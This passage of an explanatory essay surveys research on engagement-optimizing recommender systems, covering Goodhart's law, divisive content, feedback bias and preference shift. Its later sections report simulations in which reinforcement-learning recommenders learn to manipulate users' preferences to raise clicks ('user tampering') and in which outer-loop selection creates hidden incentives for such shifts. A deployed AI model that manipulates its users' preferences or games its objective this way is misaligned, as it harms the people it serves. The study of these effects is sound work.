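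El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse example, in which the expected goal falls without limit although the discrepancy averages zero at every level of the goal. The discrepancy's only unusual feature is that its tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest. In a feed, the worst posts would usually get no more undeserved engagement than other posts, but would occasionally get an enormous amount.

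### When attention is limited

A feed can also go from helping to harming without a heavy tail. In an example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall utility is the sum of the four scores. A cap of 100 on the sum of the squared scores represents the limits on attention and screen space.

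Suppose a feed starts with scores of 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality raises the total at first, because the high scores fall by less than the low scores rise. The total peaks at 20, when all four scores are 5. The system continues past this point because its objective doesn't include diversity or well-being. If those two scores can fall to zero, revenue and engagement quality end at 7.1 each, and the total drops to 14.1, below where it started.

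Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that, under their assumptions, optimizing any fixed objective that omits something people care about eventually leaves them worse off, if the omitted thing can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot make up for the loss. People do better in the model if the designer keeps revising the objective, much as platforms did when they moved from clicks to watch time and then to surveys.

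*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result called "Goldilocks' Law". A system with limited capabilities can improve on the status quo by pursuing an imperfect objective, but a sufficiently capable system pursuing the same objective causes a catastrophe. The theorem is about agents in general. A recommender that can only reorder existing posts can do much less damage, though it can do more if the platform also generates posts on demand.

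### Choosing a recommender by a faulty test

Companies select whole systems as well as posts, and the same problem can arise there. YouTube's agents, for example, screen new objectives with offline proxies before any live test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate such a choice. Each item is a number, and the user's true taste is 0.2. What the user wants at any moment is a blend of that taste and everything they have seen so far (the simulation doesn't test whether real feeds change people's wants this way). After each item, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the recommender moves in that direction by a step that shrinks over time. The candidate systems differ only in the size of the step.

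The test used to choose among the candidate systems models the user's taste correctly but underestimates how strongly past items influence it. Across 100,000 candidates, the test score and the true score have a correlation of 0.8. Yet the system with the highest test score, 61,099, has a true score of only 986, while the best available system has a true score of 56,539. The two systems have similar step settings, 0.19 and 0.31.

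The example is more extreme than it first appears because of how it defines satisfaction. An exact match earns 100,000 points in one round, a miss of 0.01 earns about 9,000, and a miss of 0.1 earns about 100. The highest totals therefore depend on a few near-perfect hits, which a small change in the user's behavior can eliminate. Few people's enjoyment of a feed is that sensitive to small changes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example isn't compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. It is still a fair warning that a high correlation across all candidates guarantees very little about the top-ranked one.

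### Which case is closest to a real feed?

All of these results depend on assumed distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open how to infer the discrepancy's tail from a sample, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the discrepancy's tail for a live feed.

The nearest evidence comes from Kwa and colleagues, who used two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training, to score tens of thousands of text samples, some random and some written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal and one was ambiguous, so they judged the errors to be probably light-tailed. Reward models and engagement predictors are both learned proxies, but their errors come from different people doing different tasks.

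A score like X's cannot have an infinitely long tail, because it adds up weighted probabilities and no probability exceeds 1. What matters is whether value to users starts to fall within the range of scores a feed selects from. A platform could test this without knowing the shape of any distribution. It could show randomly chosen users posts from around the top 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1% of predicted engagement and ask what each post was worth to them. If the ratings peaked at 10% and then fell, the platform would know that choosing posts with even higher predicted engagement served users worse.

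Some evidence suggests that people usually engage with the posts they say they value. Cunningham writes that, in his experience, answers to most survey questions, such as whether a post was worth the person's time, correlate highly with engagement. But those answers often correlate negatively with outside measures of quality, because people also rate misinformation as informative. A leaked Facebook analysis from 2019 also found higher predicted engagement for low-quality posts. Cunningham cautions that if a platform already penalizes low quality, it shows a low-quality post only when the post's engagement is unusually high. Quality and engagement will then look negatively correlated among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated among all posts.

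The best evidence for the benign case comes from a Netflix experiment described in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* by Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked at the company during the study. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix gave some of 8.56 million subscribers each improvement to its recommender as it came out and kept the rest on a frozen version. The improved system raised viewing hours by 0.37%. Subscribers also finished 1.3% more titles, by a measure that counts up to 45 minutes of viewing as finishing, and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings.

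Aridor and colleagues attribute the gain to better matching. When a recommender has little data on a less popular title, it recommends hits instead. A better recommender can predict who would enjoy the less popular title. Recommendations did shift from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles. The match between viewers and the average title they played stayed about the same, with slight declines on two measures, perhaps because people tried some extra titles they liked less.

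The experiment does not isolate the effect of better prediction, because the improvements included new weights on actions such as plays and thumbs. Most of its outcomes are also forms of engagement. For that reason, an earlier Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), does not draw precise conclusions about viewers' welfare from gains in viewing. Still, the increases in finished titles and thumbs-up are what one would expect if engagement and value mostly went together.

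Netflix has some advantages over a social feed, though. It chooses its catalog, while a social platform draws on whatever its users publish, including posts that appeal mainly because they make people angry. A viewer who plays a film also commits far more time than someone who answers a post.

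## When does better prediction favor divisive content?

Divisive content consists of posts that express or provoke hostility between groups, especially political ones. A system that predicts engagement perfectly will rank such posts highly only if people engage with them, and plenty of people would rather engage with recipes. The general argument becomes an argument about division only under further conditions, which a platform or an outside researcher could check:

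1. Hostile posts attract people who would not choose them on reflection.
2. Hostile posts get more reactions than other posts do.
3. The objective gives those reactions a heavy weight.
4. People with extreme views react more than others, and their reactions affect what everyone sees.

A feed can become divisive even when readers' impulses and judgment agree. Some readers really do want attacks on the other side, and a recommender that predicts engagement better will show them those attacks. Any harm then falls mainly on other people. Conflict between impulse and judgment matters for whether a divisive feed also serves its own readers badly.

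### Impulse against judgment

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model this conflict in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. When a guest empties the bowl, the host can't tell from that alone whether the guest wants a refill or hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as the user's real ones. The user reads posts one at a time. After each post, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. With probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and his coauthors call p the "moreishness" of the content. A post is worth v on average while the reflective self is interested and nothing afterward,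 and reading it always costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected number of posts read, T, and the expected net benefit, S, are then

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts the user wanted and the second covers those the user read after wanting to stop. The table shows an example with v = 3 and W = 1.

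| Content | q | p | Posts read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.80 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the changes double the session from five posts to ten, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other halves it. If a platform keeps making the content more moreish, sessions lengthen until the user gains nothing from a visit. Just past that point, the user foresees that a visit isn't worthwhile and quits abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content with the highest engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit.

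This result weakens a common defense of the platforms. Meta testified in 2021 that pushing users toward increasingly extreme content was not in Facebook's long-term interest, according to a question from Senator Coons printed with the company's written answers to the US Senate (Meta, 2023). In the model, the risk of losing users restrains a platform only when they no longer benefit from using it. Real users may stay even longer. The model assumes that people correctly estimate what a visit is worth, but someone who underestimates the pull of the feed could keep coming back even when visits leave them worse off.

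Moreishness isn't always bad, since posts that appeal to impulse can also be more valuable. Engagement can also mislead without it, as when a long series of instructional videos holds people for longer than one short video that would have answered their question. But if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing the user's benefit. These conditions roughly hold for a reader who follows political quarrels deliberately and leaves once they stop being interesting, however hostile the posts are.

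### Do hostile posts get more reactions?

In a 2018 note on how Facebook enforces its rules, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "people will engage disproportionately with more sensationalist and provocative content". He said the company's research suggested that engagement rises as a post approaches the limit of what the rules allow, wherever Facebook sets that limit. If so, stricter rules would only move the point where engagement peaks. Facebook therefore planned to demote this "borderline" content, as Packt Hub reported at the time. Without demotion, a system that predicted engagement more accurately would find the posts near the limit more reliably.

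An independent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments from a random group of people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a ProMarket article by one of the researchers, describes toxic content as rude, disrespectful or hostile and reports that the experiment had 742 participants. In a 2023 draft, the researchers classified 6.6% of the content on people's screens as toxic.

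In one experiment, people who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms, saw fewer ads, and wrote less toxic posts. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found evidence that toxicity makes people curious and that more engagement doesn't necessarily mean greater welfare. These findings support the ideas that impulse and judgment can differ and that hostility holds attention. But the first experiment covers all kinds of toxicity, so it doesn't separate the effect of attacks on a political out-group from that of ordinary rudeness.

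Better prediction does not always favor divisive content. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors. One trial relied on users' reports to filter comments, and the other used a classifier that scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them. The filters changed what people saw, but the researchers found no change in visits, participation or how much offensive content people wrote. Perhaps people open Nextdoor for news of a lost cat or a burst pipe, whether or not they see insults there. If so, better prediction of visits would give hostile posts little advantage on a platform like this.

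### How much the objective rewards reactions

Hostile posts may get more comments and shares, but that won't raise their position in a ranking that ignores both. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models what happens as a ranking gives such reactions more weight.

In the model, people want to learn an unknown fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with a private estimate, and each news item reports another. Both sets of estimates follow bell curves centered on the truth. People are more likely to click items near the top of the ranking, and most prefer items that lean the same way they do. After clicking, a person may "highlight" the item by liking or sharing it, but only if its estimate is close to their own. An item earns one point for each click and η extra points for each highlight, and the items with the most points go to the top.

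Germano and his coauthors assume that people with extreme estimates highlight more. In the simplest version of their formula, the probability that someone is the kind of person who highlights at all is 1 − e^(−d²/2), where d is the number of standard deviations between that person's estimate and the center. This is zero at the center, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. In the long run, the clicks that go to items reporting an estimate y are roughly proportional to

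(1 + η × h(y)) × f(y)

where f(y) is how common such items are and h(y) is the number of highlights they get per click.

Suppose moderate items get 0.02 highlights per click and extreme items get 0.10 (these figures are invented). When η is zero, highlights have no effect. When η is 10, the ratio of clicks on an extreme item to clicks on a moderate one is 1.7 times what it would be if both had the same highlight rate. When η is 100, it is 3.7 times as high, and this multiple can never exceed 5, the ratio of the two highlight rates. Raising η makes an existing difference in highlight rates affect clicks more, but it doesn't create that difference.

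In a simulation by Germano and colleagues, raising the weight on highlights (η) from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6. The gap between what left-leaning and right-leaning people read grew from 1.8 to 2.8. They call this "crowding out the truth". The effect reverses if everyone is equally likely to highlight. Most people's estimates are near the truth, so most highlights then go to accurate items, and raising η reduces both distances.

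The ranking in this model counts past reactions and doesn't predict anything, so a higher η represents a different objective, not a more accurate system. Personalization is the closest thing in the model to better prediction. It gives left-leaning and right-leaning people separate rankings that discount the other side's reactions. This raises engagement and widens the gap between what the two sides read, even when everyone is equally likely to highlight, but it doesn't significantly change how far people's reading is from the truth. The model also has no measure of hostility, and an item far from the center can still be polite.

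### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook's move to "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018 provides a rough test, because it raised the weight on reactions. Germano and colleagues used 26,558 Ipsos poll interviews from June 2017 to June 2018 to compare Italians who relied on the internet to form political opinions with those who did not. After the change, the internet group became 4.6 to 5.8 percentage points more likely, relative to the others, to place themselves on the left or right instead of at or near the center. Before the change, 36% of all respondents had done so. The difference became statistically clear only from the third month.

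Affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth toward their own political side and toward the other, also rose in the internet group. It rose by 0.067 points on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.57, or about 0.12 standard deviations. The paper's text gives 0.9 instead, which must be an error.

Germano and colleagues compared Facebook users in the United States with US users of other social media, using 11,234 responses to Pew Research Center surveys. After the change, Facebook users became 4 to 7 percentage points more likely, relative to the others, to call themselves very liberal or very conservative. The share before the change was 19%.

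These results fit the model, but other explanations remain possible. The Italian polls did not ask about Facebook use, so Germano and colleagues relied on internet use instead. Italy also held a general election in March 2018. The results hold when interviews from January to March are excluded, but the election could still have affected later interviews. The American comparison uses three surveys from before the change and three from after it, spread over more than three years. Facebook also changed personalization at the same time, counting reactions from non-friends at only 0.3 to 0.5 of their usual value.

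A company can also reverse this condition without changing its predictions. Platforms sometimes weaken the rewards for engagement as an emergency measure, and according to *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, some have permanently removed an incentive for commenting and sharing.

### Who does the reacting

The model's result depends on people with extreme views reacting more than others, and there is good evidence that they do so for politics. Germano and colleagues cite two studies of Facebook. Bakshy and colleagues (2015) studied more than 10 million American users and found that the political and world news they shared clustered at the ideological ends, while sports, entertainment and travel stories did not. Braghieri and colleagues (2025) found that extreme articles were about four times as likely as others to reach 100 shares. Where this pattern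 doesn't hold, as with restaurant reviews or practical health advice in the first weeks of Covid-19, ranking by reactions may well help people find better information.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues tested the whole mechanism on people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). In May and June 2025, they first showed 432 Americans lists of ten news items about gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Each list covered one event, with two items from each of five political positions from left to right. Participants clicked one item, read it, and said whether they would like or share it.

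Each step up the list made an item about 9% more likely to be clicked, so the top item was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. People also favored items that matched their own position. About half of the participants on the far left and 47% of those on the far right said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30% to 40% of the rest. This difference is considerably smaller than the one Germano and colleagues assume.

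In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed in response to earlier participants' choices. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same ranking. The other gave a like or share 100 extra points and kept separate rankings for the left, center and right. In the second version, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme items from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. For right-leaning participants, far-right items rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2.

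D'Ignazi and colleagues changed the reward and the personalization together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In their simulations, both increased the reading of extreme content, and personalization had the larger effect on the gap between left and right. They ran each version only three times per topic. The increase in extreme clicks was not statistically significant for climate change, and the gap between the sides did not grow for gender policies. Participants, who were paid, had to click something on a page that looked like search results, and they could not leave or write an angry reply.

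The participants in the center may be the most informative group on the effects of better prediction. They had their own ranking in the second version, and their clicks did not change significantly. Moderates on the left and right shared rankings with the extremes on their side. This suggests that extreme people's reactions do the most harm when a system pools them with other people's. A recommender with enough data to predict each person's reactions separately and well should depend less on what the users who react most liked. It would show those users more of what they react to, but would have less reason to show the same posts to everyone else.

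### When the objective is right but feedback is uneven

Hostile posts can gain an advantage even when the system's objective isn't faulty. *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) studies a system whose objective matches users' utility exactly. The system shows one post at a time and learns the post's value only if the user reacts. Some posts provoke reactions more often than others for reasons unrelated to their value. For example, an excellent educational post may get few reactions because people have nothing to say about it.

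Suppose an educational post and an incendiary one are equally valuable, but users react to the educational one 1% of the time and the incendiary one 10% of the time. A system that shows each post 1,000 times will get about 10 reactions to the educational post and 100 to the incendiary one. A system that keeps showing each post until it has 100 reactions will show the educational post about 10,000 times and the incendiary one about 1,000 times. Which post a system favors therefore depends on how it treats views that get no reaction.

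Dai and colleagues prove this for algorithms with "no regret", whose average performance eventually catches up with that of always showing the best post. Some of these algorithms show a post more often as its reaction rate rises, some show it less often, and others show it about equally often. One of their algorithms always shows a post more often if it gets more reactions, unless the post is already the best available. Even when an algorithm shows posts equally often, the incendiary post collects more visible reactions, which may encourage people to write more posts like it.

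For a fixed set of posts, this bias should fade as the system learns which ones are best. But a social feed constantly receives new posts, so the system never finishes learning. Better prediction could reduce the bias, because a model that can evaluate a new post from its content, as Instagram's now can, depends less on waiting for reactions.

### When better prediction removes hostile posts

A more accurate system may also learn that a particular person dislikes hostile posts, and show them fewer. Whether this outweighs the other effects depends on how people's reactions differ. In the bus network example, the taunt scored 0.095 and the explanation 0.048, mostly because the reader was likely to reply to the taunt. For a second reader who likes and dismisses the taunt as often as the first but never replies, it would score −0.055.

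Suppose an old system can't tell these two kinds of reader apart and gives the taunt its average score for both. If 80% of readers are repliers, the average is 0.065, and everyone sees the taunt first. A better system would stop showing it first to the 20% who never reply. If only 30% are repliers, the average is −0.010, and nobody sees the taunt first. A better system would show it first to that 30%. The old system switches from showing the taunt first to nobody to showing it first to everyone when repliers reach about 69% of readers. Better prediction can therefore shrink or enlarge the taunt's audience, depending on what share of readers are repliers.

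The replier in this example rated the taunt three out of ten but answered it anyway. Better prediction shows fewer hostile posts to people who dislike and ignore them, but more to people who dislike them and can't resist replying. A "not interested" button helps the second group only if they press it often enough to outweigh their replies.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the largest relevant experiment, which compared predictive ranking with no prediction among 8 million users of a video platform in India that resembles TikTok. When random posts replaced the ranking, exposure to toxic posts, chiefly hateful ones about minorities, fell by 27%, but use of the platform fell by 35%. If both figures count posts viewed, the toxic share of what people saw was about 12% higher on the random feed than on the ranked one. People on the random feed also shared a larger proportion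 of the toxic posts they saw, but they shared fewer toxic posts in total, mainly because they viewed fewer posts of any kind, according to the study's breakdown.

An average like this can hide opposite changes for different users. A random feed gives everyone the same mix, so people who seek out hateful posts see fewer of them, while people to whom the ranking had shown few may see more. Kalra found that users who had mostly engaged with "good morning" greetings were the least likely to share toxic posts during the experiment. A ranking that predicted engagement well would probably show these users very few toxic posts.

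A platform could test which effect dominates by randomly assigning people to a more accurate or a less accurate predictor for several months, with the same weights and the same candidate posts. It would need to score every post for hostility and ask a sample of users how much they valued the posts they saw. It could also ask these users beforehand whether they wanted to see hostile posts, and check the logs for how often they responded to such posts. The benign effect would dominate if the more accurate predictor showed fewer hostile posts to people who dislike and ignore them, without showing more to people who dislike them but respond.

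Two further checks would help explain the result. One is to ask people how long they meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they did. Staying much longer than they meant to suggests moreish content. The other is to see whether, among new posts that users rate equally, those with more reactions are shown more often. The platform would have to report the share of hostile posts separately for each group of users, because it could fall on average while rising for people who dislike such posts but reply to them anyway.

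## Does personalization grow more extreme over time?

Two people can join a platform, get similar feeds at first, and see very different ones a few months later. Three processes can cause this, and arguments about "rabbit holes" often fail to distinguish them. The system may learn each person's fixed tastes more accurately. It may narrow the feed because it trains on responses to its own earlier choices. Or what the system shows may change the person's tastes, which is called a preference shift.

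A recommender learning a fixed taste eventually has little left to learn. A new account usually gets posts that suit an average user. If its owner already has strong political views, the feed will become more political until it matches those views, then settle, even though the owner hasn't changed. Better learning can also make feeds more varied. In the Netflix experiment by Aridor and colleagues, the improved recommender raised the number of different titles each subscriber played by 1.2%, about twice the percentage rise in total plays.

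A feed can become narrower by chance. Suppose a reader clicks 30% of posts about cooking and 30% of posts about cycling. The system tries ten of each, and the reader happens to click four cooking posts and two cycling posts. The system now estimates the click rates at 40% and 20%, so it shows only cooking. After a hundred more cooking posts, the reader has clicked about 34 out of 110, and the estimate has fallen to 31%, close to the true rate. But the estimate for cycling stays at 20%, because the system no longer collects evidence about it, so cycling never returns. The system can check its predictions only for the posts it shows, and those predictions are accurate, so it doesn't detect the error.

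After several hundred cooking posts, the reader might really lose interest in cycling. The click logs wouldn't show this, because they contain no recent cycling posts. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that when a system keeps retraining, it is hard to tell whether the system has learned about its users or the users have changed. Occasionally showing everyone a few random posts would help. If the reader still clicks 30% of the random cycling posts, they are still interested in cycling and only the feed has narrowed.

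### How a small difference grows

A simple model of preference shift comes from De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. A reader's opinion on some topic is a number x between 0 and 1. The system shows a post with stance r. Because the model assumes that people engage more with posts they agree with, the system picks r = 1 if x is above 0.5 and r = 0 otherwise. The post then moves the reader's opinion:

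xₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)xₜ + αrₜ

Here α is the influence of one post. If α is 0.1, the reader moves a tenth of the way toward each post. The move makes the reader's next response more one-sided, which confirms the system's choice, and the system shows the same stance again. Two readers who start almost together end up far apart:

| Posts seen | Reader starting at 0.52 | Reader starting at 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
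| 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Much of this result comes from the lack of moderate posts. If the system could match each post to the reader's exact opinion, r would equal x and the opinion would never move. A more precise recommender with plenty of moderate posts could therefore be safer than a crude one that only sorts people into two groups.

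Showing some random posts also slows the loop. If one post in five has a random stance, the average post shown to a reader on the upper side has a stance of 0.9, so the reader drifts toward 0.9 instead of 1. A reader near the middle may change sides. A single random post with a stance below 0.32 is enough to move the reader at 0.52 across the middle, and the system then starts pulling the other way. In simulations by De Pasquale and colleagues, more random posts reduced both polarization and engagement. They note that real people sometimes engage with posts that offend them, which this model leaves out.

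In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, Davidson and Ye (2025) simulate a feed closer to TikTok's, in which people can like, dislike or ignore a video and vary how long they watch it. Populations that started out neutral were more likely to become polarized, while those that were already polarized did not become more so. Recommending viral videos reduced polarization. The effect of popularity depends on who does the reacting, so this result does not necessarily contradict the model by Germano and colleagues, in which ranking by other people's reactions favored extreme items.

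### Making people easier to predict

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a stronger claim in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that a recommender can raise its score by changing people to make them more predictable, and that people with more extreme political views may be easier to predict.

If a reader is equally likely to click a left-wing or a right-wing headline, no system can predict the choice correctly more than half the time. A system that always guesses left-wing will be right 90% of the time if the reader comes to choose that headline nine times out of ten. A recommender that already predicts its current users as well as possible can therefore improve only if its users become more predictable.

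Whether a recommender learns to change users' preferences depends on how it is trained. A myopic recommender maximizes the chance of an immediate response, while a long-horizon recommender maximizes total engagement over many steps. Suppose post A gets a click 30% of the time and has no lasting effect. Post B gets a click 10% of the time but raises the reader's click rate on the next ten posts from 30% to 40%. Over all eleven posts, the expected total is 3.3 clicks if the reader sees A first and 4.1 if the reader sees B first. The myopic recommender therefore shows A, and the long-horizon one shows B, which it can choose by comparing expected totals, without any concept of persuasion.

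Long-horizon recommenders usually rely on reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's choices by trial and error to increase a total reward. De Pasquale and colleagues write that these methods are still largely experimental and that few production systems use them. But *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites work at YouTube and Meta that had already produced significant gains in real use.

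### What Carroll and colleagues simulated

Carroll and colleagues represent a person's preferences and each item as vectors (lists of numbers). The person's engagement with an item is the inner product of the two vectors, which is high when they point in the same direction. The system offers a selection of items, and the person picks one at random, with a higher chance of picking items they like better.

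The person's preferences then change, following a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their own tastes. Simulated people drift toward preferences that the content they expect to see would satisfy, while also trying to satisfy their current tastes. For example, someone whose feed is nearly all jazz will get more out of it by learning to like jazz.

In the experiment, preferences are represented as directions on a circle, and everyone starts near 130 degrees. People whose preferences are around 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a system can get more engagement from them. A long-horizon recommender can therefore increase engagement by shifting people's preferences toward one of these regions. A myopic recommender optimizes only immediate engagement, but it shifts preferences too. It keeps showing the content that gets the most engagement now, people come to expect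 that content, and their preferences adapt.

Carroll and colleagues score the items people chose against three sets of preferences: those people had at the time, those they had initially, and those they would have developed if the system had shown them random items. The last two scores are low when a recommender has led people to things they would not otherwise have wanted. The "penalized" systems in the table trained on all three scores instead of current engagement alone.

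| Score by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalized myopic | Penalized long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender's total score was 35% lower than the myopic one's. This understates the difference in preference shift, because the total includes current engagement, on which the long-horizon recommender did 31% better. The other two scores add up to 4.00 for the myopic recommender and −1.17 for the long-horizon one. An A/B test that recorded only engagement would have favored the long-horizon recommender, even though it shifted people's preferences the most. Penalizing the long-horizon recommender removed most of the problem but reduced its engagement by 30%.

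A real company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from logs of what people saw and chose, and used it to predict the effects of a new recommender. The model overestimated the unpenalized long-horizon system's score, predicting 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked that system well below the penalized one.

These results come from a simulation, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences. Real settings may not reward such shifts. The standard of comparison is also debatable. Ashton and Franklin object that people welcome some changes in their tastes. One of the two, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A cooking feed that slowly taught this person to enjoy mushrooms could score badly on Carroll and colleagues' measure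 even though the person wanted the change. Ashton and Franklin would have recommenders learn people's meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences), though they concede that a system might learn to change those as well.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, compare a recommender with the same recommender trained in a world where recommendations don't affect people's later preferences. By their definition, the real recommender exploits "user tampering" if the two would make different recommendations in at least one situation.

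Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender shows a person 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" reader clicks 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes this reader more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

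The system learned a three-stage strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the reader's politics. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, although the reader rarely clicked them. It then switched to left-wing articles for the second half. This strategy could increase total clicks. Showing seven right-wing articles instead of seven left-wing ones would lose about 2.1 expected clicks, but if the right-wing articles raised the reader's click rate all the way to 75%, the last fifteen articles would bring 5.25 extra clicks.

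The system did the reverse for right-wing readers. It did neither for centrists, because its choices had no effect on what they clicked. It used the same strategy on types of reader that were absent from its training. So the strategy seems to depend on which readers the system could influence, not on a general preference for one side.

However, a much cruder method got about as many clicks. It showed random articles for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced tampering when a safer method did about as well. The comparison is also encouraging, because a company in this position could give up tampering while losing few clicks.

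### Is a myopic recommender safe?

A company could try to avoid such incentives by training its recommender only on the next response. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that this may fail if a second process selects among recommenders. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own input data, such as its users' behavior.

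Krueger and colleagues first tested simple learners in a game with two moves, "defect" and "cooperate". Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A myopic learner should always defect, so cooperation is a warning sign that later effects are influencing the choice. Ordinary myopic learners nearly always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop, which at regular intervals replaced the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best. Many learners then cooperated, because those that happened to cooperate scored higher and the outer loop copied them.

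Another myopic method sometimes failed even without an outer loop, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move tended to match its previous one, so it partly credited the current move with the reward from the previous move.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article increased a person's interest in similar ones, and people came back more often if they liked the top article. An outer loop that selected for accuracy made accuracy rise faster, but also produced larger and faster changes in people's interests and in who used the service. When recommenders with and without the outer loop were equally accurate, those with it caused more shift above 60% accuracy and less below. This is unusually direct support for the idea that better predictors can be more dangerous. However, Krueger and colleagues built preference shift into the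 simulation, so it can show only what makes the shift larger.

YouTube's agents, described earlier, form a similar outer loop because they keep the versions of a model that do best in live tests. A version could win such a test by changing people's tastes in a profitable direction before the test ended. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by rotating recommenders among separate groups of users, so that no recommender would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

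### When tastes stay put

Even a recommender with no plan at all can change people if it repeats itself. In a model by Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, each item pulls a person's preferences toward it if the person likes it and pushes them away if not. The strength of the effect is proportional to how much the person likes or dislikes the item. If a system shows the same item over and over, the person's affinity for it, a, follows

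1/aₜ² − 1 = (1 + η)⁻²ᵗ × (1/a₀² − 1)

where a₀ is the initial affinity, t is the number of showings and η is the strength of influence. An affinity of 1 is a perfect match. If η is 0.1 and the person barely likes the item at first, with an affinity of 0.1, it takes 32 showings to raise the affinity above 0.9. In this model, a recommender can get excellent ratings without finding out much about anyone. It only has to pick something the person doesn't dislike and keep showing it.

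But Dean and Morgenstern also prove that personalization doesn't have to change people's preferences. If the system knows someone's initial preferences and the available items are varied enough, it can find a mix whose effects on those preferences roughly cancel out. For example, a reader whose taste lies midway between cooking and cycling will drift toward cooking if the feed shows only cooking posts, but not if it shows both equally. Under further conditions, the system can also infer the initial preferences from the person's reactions, even though collecting those reactions changes the preferences slightly.

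This kind of stability may matter even on a platform that never recommends anything harmful. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues at Cornell, Meta and Northeastern assume that all harmful content is elsewhere on the internet. People find it only when they reject the feed's suggestions and look for something themselves. The probability of harm is then the probability that someone rejects the feed times the share of harmful items in what they would choose on their own.

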